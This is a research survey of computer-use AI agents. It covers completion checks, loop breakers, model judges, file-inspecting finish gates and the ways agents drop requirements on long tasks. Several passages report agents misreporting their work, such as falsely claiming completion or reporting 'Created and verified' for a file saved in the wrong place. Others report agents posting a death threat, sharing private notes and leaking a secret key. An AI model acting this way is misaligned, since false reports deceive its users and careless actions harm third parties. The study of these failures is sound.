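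In one run, the task was to make a presentation's slide numbers red. The agent changed one master slide (a template that controls many slides) and claimed completion. The judge rejected the claim because the number was still grey and the file was unsaved. The agent looked up instructions, learned that a presentation can have several master slides, and corrected the second one. The judge rejected the next claim because the file was still unsaved, then accepted the third.

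The loop breaker runs after every action and has three levels.

| Level | Trigger | What the agent must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | The same action on the same target changes nothing visible twice | Switch to another kind of input, such as a keyboard shortcut |
| 2 | The same screen appears three times in a row without progress | Change the overall strategy, for instance by editing the file with code |
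| 3 | A model that reads the recent trajectory recommends a switch | Avoid the repeated action and choose an alternative |

Han and colleagues chose the thresholds by hand and did not test other values. The rules for the first two levels also appear in the agent's prompt, so they depend partly on the model following them.

The framework also has a search tool, which returns written instructions for unfamiliar software. The table shows the average OSWorld score on 361 tasks with each module removed.

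| Version | Sonnet 4.6, 50 steps | Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 71.11% | 71.67% | 63.14% | 68.77% |
| No completion check | 68.53% | 68.81% | 66.00% | 67.34% |
| No loop breaker | 69.67% | 71.63% | 58.90% | 66.95% |
| No search | 68.92% | 70.04% | 62.54% | 65.82% |

One task is worth about 0.28 points, so most of these differences amount to ten tasks or fewer. The agents also ran at a temperature of 1.0, so a second run could give a somewhat different score.

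### What happened to the false claims

The completion check made false claims rarer, but by very different amounts. The numbers of failed runs in the table below are calculated from the counts and percentages that Han and colleagues report.

| Model and step budget | False claims without check | False claims with check | Failed runs without check | Failed runs with check | Change in score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
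| Sonnet 4.6, 100 steps | 105 | 91 | 110 | 99 | +2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 100 steps | 102 | 100 | 111 | 116 | +1.43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 steps | 97 | 72 | 121 | 137 | −2.86 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 15 steps | 63 | 28 | 163 | 204 | −11.3 |

The completion check worked as intended for Sonnet 4.6 at 100 steps. The model made 14 fewer false claims of completion and had 11 fewer failures, so most of the prevented claims seem to have become successes. Still, 91.9% of the remaining failures ended in a false claim.

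With the completion check, Gemini 3 Flash made only two fewer false claims at 100 steps. The share of its failures that ended in a false claim fell from 91.9% (102 of 111) to 86.2% (100 of 116), mostly because other kinds of failure increased. If total failures had stayed at 111, the share would still have been 90.1%. The counts also conflict with the scores, because both the number of failures and the average score were higher with the check. The safest reading is that the check made no clear difference to Gemini at this budget.

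At 50 steps, the check prevented 25 of Gemini's false claims, but failures rose by 16. The reported accuracy of its claims implies that correct claims also fell, from about 233 to about 211. Some of the blocked claims may have been correct, and some runs may have ended before the agent could satisfy the judge. In a separate test on 60 tasks, adding the check to a basic version of the agent raised the average number of actions per task from 16.8 to 27.3 and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89.

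With 15 steps, the check lowered Gemini's score by 11.3 points, but the share of its claims that were true rose from 75.5% to 84.3%. A user who can't easily inspect the result might prefer the version with the check.

### Are loops a cause or a symptom?

Adding the loop breaker reduced the share of steps spent in detected loops from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, both at 100 steps. Some reduction is almost guaranteed, because forcing the agent to do something different breaks up the pattern that a detector looks for. Task scores are therefore a better measure of whether the loop breaker helped. Sonnet's score rose by 0.04 points, which is less than one task, and Gemini's rose by 1.82 points.

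These gains could never have been large. Without the loop breaker, loops appeared in 12.1% of Sonnet's failed runs and 20.7% of Gemini's. If the score is roughly the share of tasks solved, then curing every failure that contained a loop would add at most

$$(1 - 0.7163) \times 0.121 \approx 0.034 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1 - 0.6695) \times 0.207 \approx 0.068$$

or 3.4 points for Sonnet and 6.8 for Gemini. The actual loop breaker removed only part of the looping. The share of failed runs with a loop fell to 9.1% for Sonnet and 16.2% for Gemini, so Sonnet's result is a weak test of whether escaping a loop leads to success. It is better evidence that detected loops have little to do with most of Sonnet's failures.

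The loop breaker's effect depends on the step budget. At 50 steps, it added 4.24 points to Gemini's score, more than twice its gain at 100. This suggests that loops cause some failures by using up steps the agent needs. With a larger budget, an agent has more time to get out of a loop without help. At 15 steps, the loop breaker lowered Gemini's score by 6.15 points, which Han and colleagues attribute to the extra actions that a forced change of approach requires.

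The modules made a larger difference on WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of 154 Windows tasks, where Gemini 3 Flash was the agent.

| Version | 50 steps | 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| No completion check | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| No loop breaker | 52.6% | 55.8% |
| No search | 49.4% | 53.9% |

Removing the loop breaker lowered the score by 5.2 points at 100 steps, or about eight tasks. The same model lost only 1.82 points on OSWorld, so the effect of loops depends on the tasks as well as the model. The completion check helped especially in office programs, where removing it lowered the 50-step score from 32.6% to 11.6%. On media tasks, removing it raised the score from 52.4% to 61.9%.

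Han and colleagues also added the modules to CoAct-1, an existing agent framework, and to their own basic agent. Both tests used Gemini 3 Flash, a limit of 100 steps and the same 60 OSWorld tasks.

| Modules added | CoAct-1 | Basic VLAA-GUI agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 65.13% | 65.05% |
| Completion check | 68.91% | 67.19% |
| Loop breaker | 66.06% | 69.00% |
| Search | 65.96% | 68.86% |
| All three | 70.34% | 77.15% |

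Of the modules, the completion check helped CoAct-1 the most and the basic agent the least. Each of the 60 tasks is worth 1.67 points, so the loop breaker's 0.93-point gain on CoAct-1 amounts to less than one task. The test is too small to rank the modules, though the full combination scored highest in both agents.

The combination might work better partly because a loop breaker tells an agent to try something else without telling it what to try. An agent that keeps opening the wrong menu because it does not know where a setting is can be forced to use the keyboard and still not find it. Breaking the loop helps only if the agent then finds a better approach, and the search tool can supply the missing instructions. Similarly, blocking failed calls reduced repetition in Gumaan's small text models but did not raise the number of tasks they solved.

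### Why a checking model approves failed work

A completion check can only be as accurate as its judge. In *Let's Think in Two Steps*, Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) found that models judging an agent's work tend to approve it even when the agent has failed, a tendency they call agreement bias.

The researchers collected about 1,300 agent runs from OSWorld and VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that often involve images. UI-TARS-1.5 produced the OSWorld runs and succeeded in 22% of them. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Flash produced the web runs and succeeded in 47%. Each judge received the task and the full sequence of screenshots and actions, then labelled the run a success, a partial success or a failure. The researchers corrected errors in the web evaluators, then compared the judges' labels with the results from both benchmarks' evaluators.

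The table gives results for four of the judges. A perfect judge would score 100% in every column.

| Judge | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Successes accepted, two-step method | Failures caught, two-step method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 34% | 90% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 55% | 88% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 64% | 87% | 78% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 86% | 78% | 85% | 87% |

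The judges rarely reject good work, but the weaker ones miss about half or more of the failures. The judges are 2025 models, and the best of them were also the least biased, so current models may do better.

The bias also appeared when the judge and the agent came from different model families, so a model's preference for its own work does not explain it. Nor does the agent's confident account, because the judges did not see any text that the agent had written. Andrade and colleagues point to the judges' own reasoning, which often justifies a flawed run. If the task is to buy the cheapest product with a certain feature, for example, a judge may approve an agent that put the first search result in the cart without comparing prices or checking out.

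Asking the judge several times helped little. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 63% of OSWorld failures with one answer and 62% with a majority vote over eight. Voting corrects occasional mistakes, but if the judge is more likely to be wrong than right, voting makes a wrong final verdict even more likely. On failed web runs, a single sampled verdict was correct only 48% of the time. Longer reasoning raised the share of OSWorld failures caught to 73%.

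In the two-step method, called self-grounded verification, the judge first sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and writes down what a good attempt should involve. It then reads the trajectory and compares it with that description. Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 81% of OSWorld failures this way without extended reasoning. *VLAA-GUI* similarly derives success criteria from the instruction.

When an agent solves few tasks, a judge's approvals are less often right, as are the agent's own completion claims. On the OSWorld runs, where only 22% succeeded, the ordinary version of Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97% of the successes and rejected 63% of the failures. Although 71% of its verdicts were correct, only about 43% of the runs it accepted were real successes. With the two-step method, it accepted 92% of the successes and rejected 81% of the failures, so about 58% of the runs it accepted were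 real successes.

During a live task, an agent can also claim completion again after a rejection. If the judge catches a share $c$ of false claims and each verdict is independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ false claims gets through is

$$1 - c^k$$

With $c = 0.63$, this is 37% for one claim, 60% for two and 75% for three. Verdicts on similar screens will not be independent, so the increase should be smaller in practice. Still, repeated claims are one plausible reason why most of *VLAA-GUI*'s failures ended with the judge accepting a false claim despite its strict instructions.

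Andrade and colleagues also let the judges intervene while agents were working. On VisualWebArena, the judge checked the work when the agent tried to stop. An ordinary judge raised the success rate from 45% to 46%, and the two-step judge raised it to 54%. On OSWorld, where the judge checked progress every five steps, the rate rose from 22% to 24% with the ordinary judge and 27% with the two-step judge. These are averages over three runs. The agent was the same with both judges, so the difference between their results reflects the quality of the check. This suggests that agents can recover from some false completions if the judge notices them.

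Stricter judging did little harm on the web tasks. The two-step judge wrongly rejected correct work in 7.4% of tasks, but the agent still succeeded in almost all of them, and only 0.8% of tasks turned from success into failure. In *VLAA-GUI*, checking did much more harm to Gemini 3 Flash when it had a tight step budget.

### Checking the files instead of the screen

A judge that sees only screenshots cannot reliably tell whether a file was saved or whether a spreadsheet cell contains a formula or a typed number. *StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that avoids this limitation by working mainly through code. The agent reads and edits files, application data and web pages directly, and hands a task to a screen-operating assistant only when there is no other way to complete it.

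When the main agent tries to finish, *StateAct* starts a separate "finish gate". The gate receives the user's instruction and access to the machine, but not the agent's messages, plan or explanation. It has to find the result the user asked for and inspect it with commands that read files and application data. A copy the agent made elsewhere does not count. If the gate rejects the work, the agent can try to correct it for up to three rounds.

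In one calendar task, a file in the Downloads folder contained all 14 events, but the calendar had saved only eight. The gate read the calendar's stored data and rejected the result. A judge shown the complete file could easily have approved the result.

Yang and colleagues tested the gate with Claude Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0, which has 108 long tasks. Removing only the gate lowered the share of fully completed tasks from 26.9% to 23.1%, a difference of four tasks, and lowered the average partial score from 61.6% to 57.5%. The gate sent 28 tasks back for more work, and the agent went on to fully complete six of them. It might have completed some of those six without the gate, so this result is consistent with the four-task difference.

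The gate still approved most of the failed work that reached it.

| | Fully successful | Not fully successful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gate passed the final result | 28 | 68 |
| Gate rejected the final result | 1 | 8 |

Of the 105 tasks that reached the gate, 27.6% fully succeeded, compared with 29.2% of the 96 that it passed. The gate's final approval was therefore almost no evidence that a task had succeeded, although its earlier rejections had improved some of the work.

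Reading the files solves the problem of hidden state, but a saved file can still have the wrong contents. If an agent misreads an instruction and calculates the wrong total, a gate that interprets the instruction the same way will calculate the same total and pass the result. In their audit, the researchers found that a wrong value or a misread instruction was the main cause of 38 of the 79 imperfect results. In another 14, the gate accepted a fault it could have caught, such as a result in the wrong place.

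Yang and colleagues attribute the gate's errors to this shared interpretation rather than to agreement bias, because the gate never sees the agent's account of its work. Andrade's judges did not see that account either, but unlike the gate, they saw the agent's actions and screenshots. Hiding the attempt removes one source of bias but gives the checker no independent knowledge of the correct answer.

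The gate can sometimes catch a wrong value if the evidence needed to correct it is available. In a task with 40 customer records, the gate worked out every status again from the original sources and found that one came from an outdated record. The agent then found a newer email and corrected the entry.

### Taking the decision away from the agent

*VLAA-GUI* and *StateAct* check the work after the agent says it has finished. *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a harness that ignores the agent's claim. After each attempt, a separate gate inspects the files. The task is done if they pass; otherwise the agent tries again, up to a declared limit on attempts. The agent cannot edit the gate's code or reference data, and the gate does not read the agent's transcript.

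The researchers prove that the harness always stops and never reports success without a passing verdict from the gate, but the proof doesn't guarantee that the verdict is right. Their 69 ready-made tasks mostly involve documents, data files and code, and the agents don't operate a screen. Each task comes with a program that checks it, much like an OSWorld evaluator, but an ordinary user's request has no such program.

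Bhardwaj and colleagues damaged correct files to measure how often checking programs approve bad work. They found 47 faults in checks that had already passed review. One accounting check approved an empty ledger, because a ledger with no entries balances. Another check approved a document that had all the required headings but no text beneath them.

After the researchers repaired the faults, the checks approved none of 209 damaged files. The researchers then tried a new kind of damage that kept a file's structure but removed its content, and the same checks approved 14 of 60 files (23.3%). Rejecting every file with known kinds of damage therefore did not mean the checks would reject every file with a new kind, even though they were programs with fixed rules and no tendency to agree with anyone.

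*Bounded Loops* does not compare success rates with and without the gate, so it can't show how many more tasks the gate helps agents complete. In the main test with four different agents, all 16 runs passed on the first attempt, so rejecting an attempt could not have improved the results.

An earlier version of that test did produce failures, because one agent lacked permission to write files in the normal way. When asked to create a file, the agent put it in its own scratch folder and reported "Created and verified". The gate checked the correct folder, found the work unchanged and rejected all four attempts on each task. The harness correctly reported that the agent had failed, but retries could not help until the researchers fixed the agent's configuration.

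## Losing constraints and context in long tasks

A completion check compares finished work with what the user asked for, so it works only if the checker knows every requirement. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a hotel for under €150 a night with free cancellation, and the agent books a €140 room that the user cannot cancel. The agent used the website correctly and made a real booking, but it dropped the cancellation requirement. This is constraint neglect, which means carrying out a task while dropping a requirement that the user stated or the environment supplied.

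An agent can end up with the wrong room in four ways:

- Missed requirement: the agent never takes in the words "free cancellation".
- Lost requirement: the agent sets the website's filter for free cancellation, but later picks a room from a page where the filter no longer applies.
- Outdated requirement: halfway through the task, the user writes that only refundable rooms will do. The agent does not read the message and keeps to the original request.
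- Unstated requirement: the user says nothing about cancellation, but an open email shows that the trip may not go ahead.

The final booking is the same in every case, so an evaluator that checks only the booking cannot tell the cases apart. To show that an agent lost a requirement, researchers need evidence in the trajectory that the agent once had it, such as the filter. Even then, the requirement may still be in the model's input. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses "memory limitation" for information that the harness has cut or summarised away, and "catastrophic forgetting" for a category that includes constraints the model can still read but no longer acts on.

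### Requirements that nobody stated

*JUST DO IT!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents pursue a goal even when they have reason to stop. Its benchmark, BLIND-ACT, runs on OSWorld's virtual machines and has three groups of 30 tasks. In the first, a harmless instruction becomes harmful in context. In the second, the instruction is ambiguous and a wrong guess does damage. In the third, the goal is contradictory or impossible, such as protecting confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

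A model judge read each agent's reasoning and actions to decide whether the agent intended the unwanted action and whether it carried that action out. Across nine models, agents showed the intention in 80.8% of tasks and completed the action in 41.3%.

Only the group of tasks about context directly tests unstated requirements. In one, the user asks the agent to post the contents of a text file as a comment on John Doe's post. The file contains a death threat, and agents posted it. In another, the user wants to share agenda notes with colleagues, and the agent sends the whole document, including private notes. The table gives results for this group.

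| Model | Intended the unwanted action | Carried it out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 83.3% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 96.6% | 26.6% |
| GPT-5 | 73.3% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63.3% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.3% | 36.7% |
| Average of all nine models | 81.1% | 52.5% |

Llama-3.2-11B did less harm than GPT-5 mainly because it was worse at operating the computer.

In these failures, the agent seems to have the relevant rule but does not apply it to text that it finds during the task. According to Shayegani and colleagues, the agent would refuse if the user put the same threat in the instruction. Forgetting does not explain the failures, because the user never gave an instruction that the agent could forget, the threat is in front of the agent when it copies the text, and every attempt ends within 15 steps. A larger memory would therefore not fix them. Prompts that told agents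 to consider the context, or to pause and reflect before acting, lowered the failure rates but left a substantial risk.

The 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents do this in ordinary work, because the researchers refined their tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced the behaviour. The judge also somewhat overcounted the behaviour. In a check on 48 runs by GPT-4.1, it found every case that human annotators had marked, but about one in eleven of its positive verdicts on intentions was wrong. If that error rate were the same for the other models, the average would be nearer 73%.

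A newer model made a similar mistake on a much longer task. *OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), by XLANG Lab and its collaborators, describes a run in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to finish a machine-learning project and upload the code to GitLab. At step 36, the agent displayed a settings file containing credentials and wrote that they were "not relevant". At step 56, it saw a secret key written into the program. At step 391, it confirmed that the program was in the online repository and treated the upload as complete. The run received full marks, although a separate safety check, which did not count towards the score, found the leaked key.

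The agent dismissed the credentials when it saw them, and when it saw the key, it considered only how the program used it. It did not note either time that the key should stay out of the repository. This suggests that forgetting was not the cause, even though the agent had more than 300 steps in which to forget the key.

Agents do sometimes act on such evidence. In another OSWorld 2.0 task, a student asks for help with a visa application that requires proof of $18,000, but the bank certificate shows only $12,000. Claude Opus 4.7 noticed the gap and asked the user for a new certificate, while weaker agents submitted incomplete applications. The student had told the agent to make sure there were no issues, and the website warned that it would reject applications with insufficient funds. The GitLab task included no comparable warning.

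### Tasks that take people hours

OSWorld 2.0 has 108 tasks, including filing expenses, editing video and rebuilding a machine part from an engineering drawing. Its annotators estimated that the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original OSWorld. About three quarters of the tasks involve two or more applications or online services, counting the programs that agents chose to use. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services, including email, banking and team chat, so that it could control their contents. In some tasks new messages arrive while the agent is working, and in others the agent can ask a simulated user for missing information.

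Tasks have an average of 27.25 checkpoints. The partial score gives credit for the checkpoints that the final state satisfies, while the binary score counts only tasks whose final state satisfies all of them. The table gives results at release, with a budget of 500 steps. The top three systems could take several actions in one step.

| System | Binary score | Partial score | Average steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
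| Claude Opus 4.8, several actions per step | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, several actions per step | 18.2% | 48.9% | 161 |
| GPT-5.5, several actions per step | 13.0% | 49.5% | 95 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.3% | 41.5% | 253 |
| MiniMax M3 | 4.6% | 22.3% | 327 |
| Qwen 3.7-Plus | 2.8% | 21.5% | 174 |

Newer systems have scored higher, including StateAct, which fully completed 26.9% of the tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 41.7%, but with modified tasks and grading, and XLANG Lab warns that scores are comparable only within one release of the benchmark. A newer model's partial score should be compared with the 54.8%, not the 20.6%.

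A larger step budget would probably not have helped GPT-5.5. Its binary score was about the same with 150, 300 and 500 steps, and running out of steps or time was a substantial problem in only one of its 108 runs.

Full completion became rarer as tasks grew longer.

| Estimated human time | Tasks | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax M3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 45 minutes | 25 | 20.0% | 24.0% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
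| 45 to 90 minutes | 21 | 19.0% | 19.0% | 14.3% | 9.5% |
| 90 to 137 minutes | 24 | 16.7% | 16.7% | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| 137 to 163 minutes | 21 | 5.0% | 4.8% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| 163 minutes or more | 17 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The zeros in the last row come from only 17 tasks. An agent that could complete 16% of such tasks would still fail all 17 about one time in twenty. In the top row, no model completed even a quarter of the shortest tasks. XLANG Lab also found that only 11.1% of the tasks people could finish in under half an hour were easy for agents, counting a task as easy if the models' average partial score on it was above 0.7. Agents working from occasional screenshots often can't close a moving pop-up or check an edited video, which people do easily.

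XLANG Lab then classified what agents did during their runs. Recovering from and repairing mistakes made up less than 7% of the activity of every model named in the breakdown. The researchers take this as a sign that agents rarely notice their own errors. The low share could also mean that repairs are quick, but the researchers' reading seems better because most runs ended with errors still in place.

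GPT-5.5 separately labelled the behaviour in each run, and people checked its labels. One label, "planning or goal drift", covers losing constraints as well as working on the wrong file or following an inconsistent plan. It applied to 41.7% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's runs, 48.1% of GPT-5.5's own, 53.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's and 81.5% of MiniMax M3's. Yet goal drift rarely took up more than 2% of any model's activity. It can affect many runs while taking up so little activity because dropping a requirement takes no time, and one wrong entry can spoil the result of 300 otherwise steady steps.

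### A purchase order whose rules change

In one OSWorld 2.0 task, the agent acts as an accountant preparing the month's purchase orders. A spreadsheet lists each team's requests. The manager has posted rules, including budget limits, approved vendors and several exceptions, in a team chat channel. Private messages clarify particular requests. The agent must decide which purchases to approve and enter them in a form.

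The rules change while the agent works. As the agent reads a private message from one colleague, a notification shows that someone has posted in the finance channel. As it reads a message from another, Sarah reverses an earlier decision and allows a camera for the marketing team. Later she writes to correct two errors in her approvals, raising the hardware limit from $1,000 to $2,000 and changing the approved hardware vendor to CenTech Solutions. To respond correctly, the agent has to notice the message, find the entries it affects and reconsider them, including purchases the agent has already rejected.

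Claude Opus 4.7 kept the spreadsheet's structure intact but missed a late approval for a colleague's Salesforce request, so it completed the form under outdated requirements. GPT-5.5 edited the spreadsheet's underlying file directly and overwrote a protected row instead of adding the approved purchases below it. MiniMax M3 missed the Salesforce approval, changed the protected row and listed purchases it should have left out.

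The notifications show only the beginning of each message, so an agent has to open the channel to learn what has changed. The messages stay in the channel, so an agent that missed some notifications could still find all the changes by reading it again before finishing. This failure therefore comes partly from not checking the channel at the end, as well as from inattention during the task.

Ten OSWorld 2.0 tasks change in this way. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each fully completed 30% of them, well above their rates on the whole benchmark. Ten tasks are too few to show that changing rules make a task easier, but these results give no sign that such tasks are unusually hard to finish.

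*OSWORLD 2.0* concludes that agents score lowest where they must recover or keep track of information that the instruction does not supply. The raw scores do not clearly support this. Claude Opus 4.7 had a partial score of 52.5% on tasks with many items to track and 50.4% on tasks with unstated information, but only 43.9% on tasks that need visual precision and 43.2% on tasks that involve following a tutorial. Because an agent may fail a task before it reaches the relevant difficulty, the researchers also judged whether each difficulty had actually stopped the agent. Those judgments are a better guide to causes than the scores, though they depend on how the researchers read each run.

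### An expense claim across five applications

In the reimbursement task, the user has attended a conference and given a talk, and wants to claim for registration, flights and accommodation. The request tells the agent to follow a guideline that is already open, find the receipts in the user's email, check the charges against a bank account and take personal details from an earlier report. XLANG Lab describes one run of 493 steps:

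1. By step 9 the agent has reached the part of the guideline that gives an account code for each kind of expense and explains which documents to attach.
2. Around step 100 it opens two Airbnb receipts. One lists a nightly rate, a service fee and taxes before the total of $2,353.99, so the agent has to pick the right figure.
3. At step 139 it opens an earlier expense report to find the user's employee number and cost centre, which appear nowhere else.
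4. At step 249 it compares the flights and accommodation with the bank's records.
5. At step 274 it runs a program that puts images of the evidence into three documents.
6. At step 290 it begins the new claim, and at step 492 it submits it.

The claim scored 0.76. It had errors in the location used for the daily allowance, and some images were missing from the attachments.

The agent may have forgotten the guideline's requirements or misread them. Forgetting seems plausible because the agent opened the guideline at the start and filled in the form some 280 steps later. XLANG Lab presents the task as an example of agents forgetting information that they keep only in their reasoning, but its account of the run also mentions the difficulty of reading precise rules correctly. The agent could have misread the rule about allowances at step 9 and remembered the wrong version until the end. A correct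 note of the rule from early in the run would show that the agent had first read it correctly, but the description does not include one.

### How errors add up

Long tasks give an agent more chances to make a mistake. If every step carries the same small risk of an error that the agent never corrects, the chance of a perfect result after $n$ steps is

$$P(\text{complete}) = q^n$$

where $q$ is the chance of getting through one step safely. On the original OSWorld, leading agents take about 30 steps per task and complete roughly 80% of them, which gives $q \approx 0.993$. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 steps on OSWorld 2.0 when it took one action at a time. At the same risk per step,

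$$0.8^{318/30} \approx 0.09$$

so it would complete about 9% of the tasks. It actually completed 13.9%. This is a rough calculation, because the two benchmarks use different software and the number of steps varies between tasks. It does show that a steep fall in completion is no proof that agents get worse as they go on. A constant risk at every step would produce a fall of about that size.

The checkpoints tell us more about how the errors are distributed. If an agent had the same independent chance $p$ of passing each of 27 checkpoints, a binary score of 20.6% would require

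$$p^{27} = 0.206 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx 0.94$$

The partial score would then be about 94%, but Claude Opus 4.8's was 54.8%. Conversely, an agent with a 54.8% chance of passing each checkpoint would complete fewer than one task in ten million. The checkpoints therefore cannot be independent. Failures must cluster, with the agent passing every checkpoint in some tasks and failing many in others.

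The tasks that Claude Opus 4.8 did not complete had an average score of

$$\frac{54.8 - 20.6}{100 - 20.6} \approx 43\%$$

So when it failed a task, it usually missed more than one detail. The other models' failures also clustered within tasks. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 19% of tasks and MiniMax M3 on 45%, but zeros would almost never occur if checkpoints failed independently.

One mistake can cause several failures. An agent that misses the new hardware vendor in the purchase-order task will get every affected entry wrong. An agent that cannot operate the video editor will fail most of the checkpoints in a video task, even if it has forgotten nothing. The scores alone don't show which of these happened. The figures are also approximate, because checkpoints carry different weights and their number varies between tasks.

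### Whether longer tasks fail differently

Long tasks are difficult to compare with short ones because they usually differ in more than length. Wang and colleagues tried to avoid this with HORIZON, a benchmark that lengthens the same tasks. They either inserted necessary steps, such as extra permission checks, or joined several independent tasks into one. Each longer set included all the tasks of the shorter one. For the web and command-line tasks, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini had completed in a baseline run.

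The study covered more than 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 in four settings: websites, a command line, databases and simulated robot arms. Only the web agents are computer-use agents as this report uses the term. Success rates fell as tasks got longer in every setting, usually dropping sharply after a gradual decline or a stable period. On websites, the sharp drop came after very few additional subtasks. Part of the early decline on websites may come from how the starting tasks were chosen, since a model that completed a task once by luck may fail it the next time.

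The robot results show that longer tasks can make an agent fail through planning alone. The success rate of the GPT-5 model fell from 92.6% on the shortest tasks to 7.4% on the longest, and that of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 96.3% to 3.7%. The model wrote its whole plan in a single response, which the simulator then carried out, so the model had no long series of observations to forget.

To find out why runs failed, Wang and colleagues gave the trajectories to a model judge with seven categories of failure. They grouped these into two families:

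- Failures in carrying out the task (72.5%): problems with the environment, misunderstood instructions, poor plans, and early mistakes that affect later steps.
- Limits in the agent's design (27.5%): forgotten constraints, information missing from memory, and false assumptions.

The two categories about memory therefore account for less than 27.5% of the failures, since false assumptions make up part of that share.

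The paper's main claim is that the mix of causes of failure changes as runs get longer, with poor planning and forgetting coming to dominate. Its chart of causes cannot show this change because it combines runs of all lengths within each setting. The evidence that success declines with length is considerably stronger than the evidence that the causes of failure change.

The labels are also uncertain. Two experts who labelled the same 40 failed runs reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.61, which is substantial but far from complete agreement. The judge reached 0.84 with one human annotator on 40 runs, but a judge can closely match one person's interpretation when another expert would choose a different cause.

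One web run shows how hard it can be to classify a failure. The agent had to report the total of the latest cancelled order, among other things. It found the total, $365.42, and wrote that it would report this after visiting the page for video games. It had already left the orders page too early twice, and it reached the 60-step limit without giving an answer. Wang and colleagues classify this as an accumulation of earlier errors. A reader could also call it a bad plan or a loop. It is not a clear case of forgetting, because the agent stated the correct total at step 32.

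### Dropped requirements in short commands

Agents sometimes drop half of a one-sentence request, so long tasks can't be the only cause of constraint neglect. In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent they could operate with a screen reader. Over three weeks, the participants issued 1,258 commands in 12 Windows applications during everyday computer use. GPT-5 controlled the agent, and the researchers later ran the same commands with four other models.

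GPT-5 fully completed 52.5% of the commands, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 48.5%, and the weakest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 37.9%. GPT-5 partially completed another 431 commands. Annotators found that in 89 of these, it began correctly but then lost a requirement the user had specified. Those 89 cases are 20.6% of its partial completions and about 7% of all commands. Across all five models, 22.4% of partial completions failed in this way.

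An agent can drop a requirement even in a short task. When a user asked for text in Arial at size 14, the agent in some runs changed the font but not the size. When a user asked for a centred page number in the footer, an agent inserted the number but aligned it to the right. Both requests involve two properties and take only a few actions.

The full command was also still in the model's input. The harness sent it again at every step, along with a screenshot, a text description of the interface and the recent history. When the agent stopped after changing the font, it had just received the instruction to change the size. The annotators' label does not show why it stopped. The agent may have treated the command as complete once it had made a visible change, or it may not have recognised that the second property needed a separate action.

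Related failures did depend on memory. In one case, a user asked an agent to create a new sheet in Excel and then return to the previous tab, but after creating the sheet the agent could no longer identify that tab. Kodandaram and colleagues attribute 61 of GPT-5's 597 unsuccessful commands (10.2%) to losing track of the interface in this way. Repeating the user's command does not help, because the command doesn't name the tab.

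Agents also had trouble recognising when to stop. The researchers count a termination failure when an agent stops too early, continues without changing anything useful or repeats an action without making progress. These failures occurred in 17.6% of GPT-5's partial completions and 19.1% of partial completions across all five models. In one run, the agent created a new Excel sheet as requested, but then kept adding more sheets instead of signalling that it was done. The figures combine false completion, loops and late stopping, so the rate of each can't be worked out from them.

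The participants chose what to delegate, and some avoided sensitive tasks or stopped making kinds of requests that had failed before, so the rates might be different for a wider range of work. Many commands also contained only one requirement. Among those with two or more, the share that lost a requirement must have been higher than the 7% for all commands.

Longer tasks can still make constraint neglect more common, even if agents remember early requirements as well as recent ones, because there can be more requirements to follow. If an agent has an independent 5% chance of dropping each requirement, it will satisfy both parts of a two-part command 90% of the time, but all of 27 requirements only 25% of the time. To show that the passage of time also makes neglect more likely, an experiment would have to give agents the same requirement at different points in otherwise identical tasks and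 compare how often they kept it.

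## Does limited memory explain the failures?

Forgetting is a natural explanation for errors like those in OSWorld 2.0's expense claim, and developers often give the same explanation when an agent repeats itself. The argument that limited memory causes such failures has three premises:

1. The harness discards or compresses the agent's history.
2. The agent needed some of what the harness removed.
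3. Restoring that information would have prevented the failure.

What looks like forgetting can be any of three faults:

- Storage: the information is no longer in the prompt or in any notes.
- Retrieval: the information is in a file, a log or a distant part of a long prompt, but the agent does not find it.
- Use: the information is in front of the model when it chooses an action, but it does not affect the choice.

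A larger memory directly fixes only storage faults. It may even make retrieval harder, because the agent has more to search.

### What harnesses keep

Harnesses often keep text for longer than images. *Skill-Guided Continuation Distillation for GUI Agents* (2026) describes a harness that does this on OSWorld-Verified. Besides the current screen, the prompt contains the three most recent past screenshots, each with the agent's reasoning and action. For older steps, it contains only the text. At step 50, for example, the agent can read that it clicked Save at step 12, but it can no longer see the resulting screen.

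Agents drop screenshots first because they take up a lot of context. *Less is More* (2025) measured the trade-off with Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on recorded phone tasks from the Android in the Wild dataset.

| What the model receives | Tokens | Computation (trillion operations) | Correct steps |
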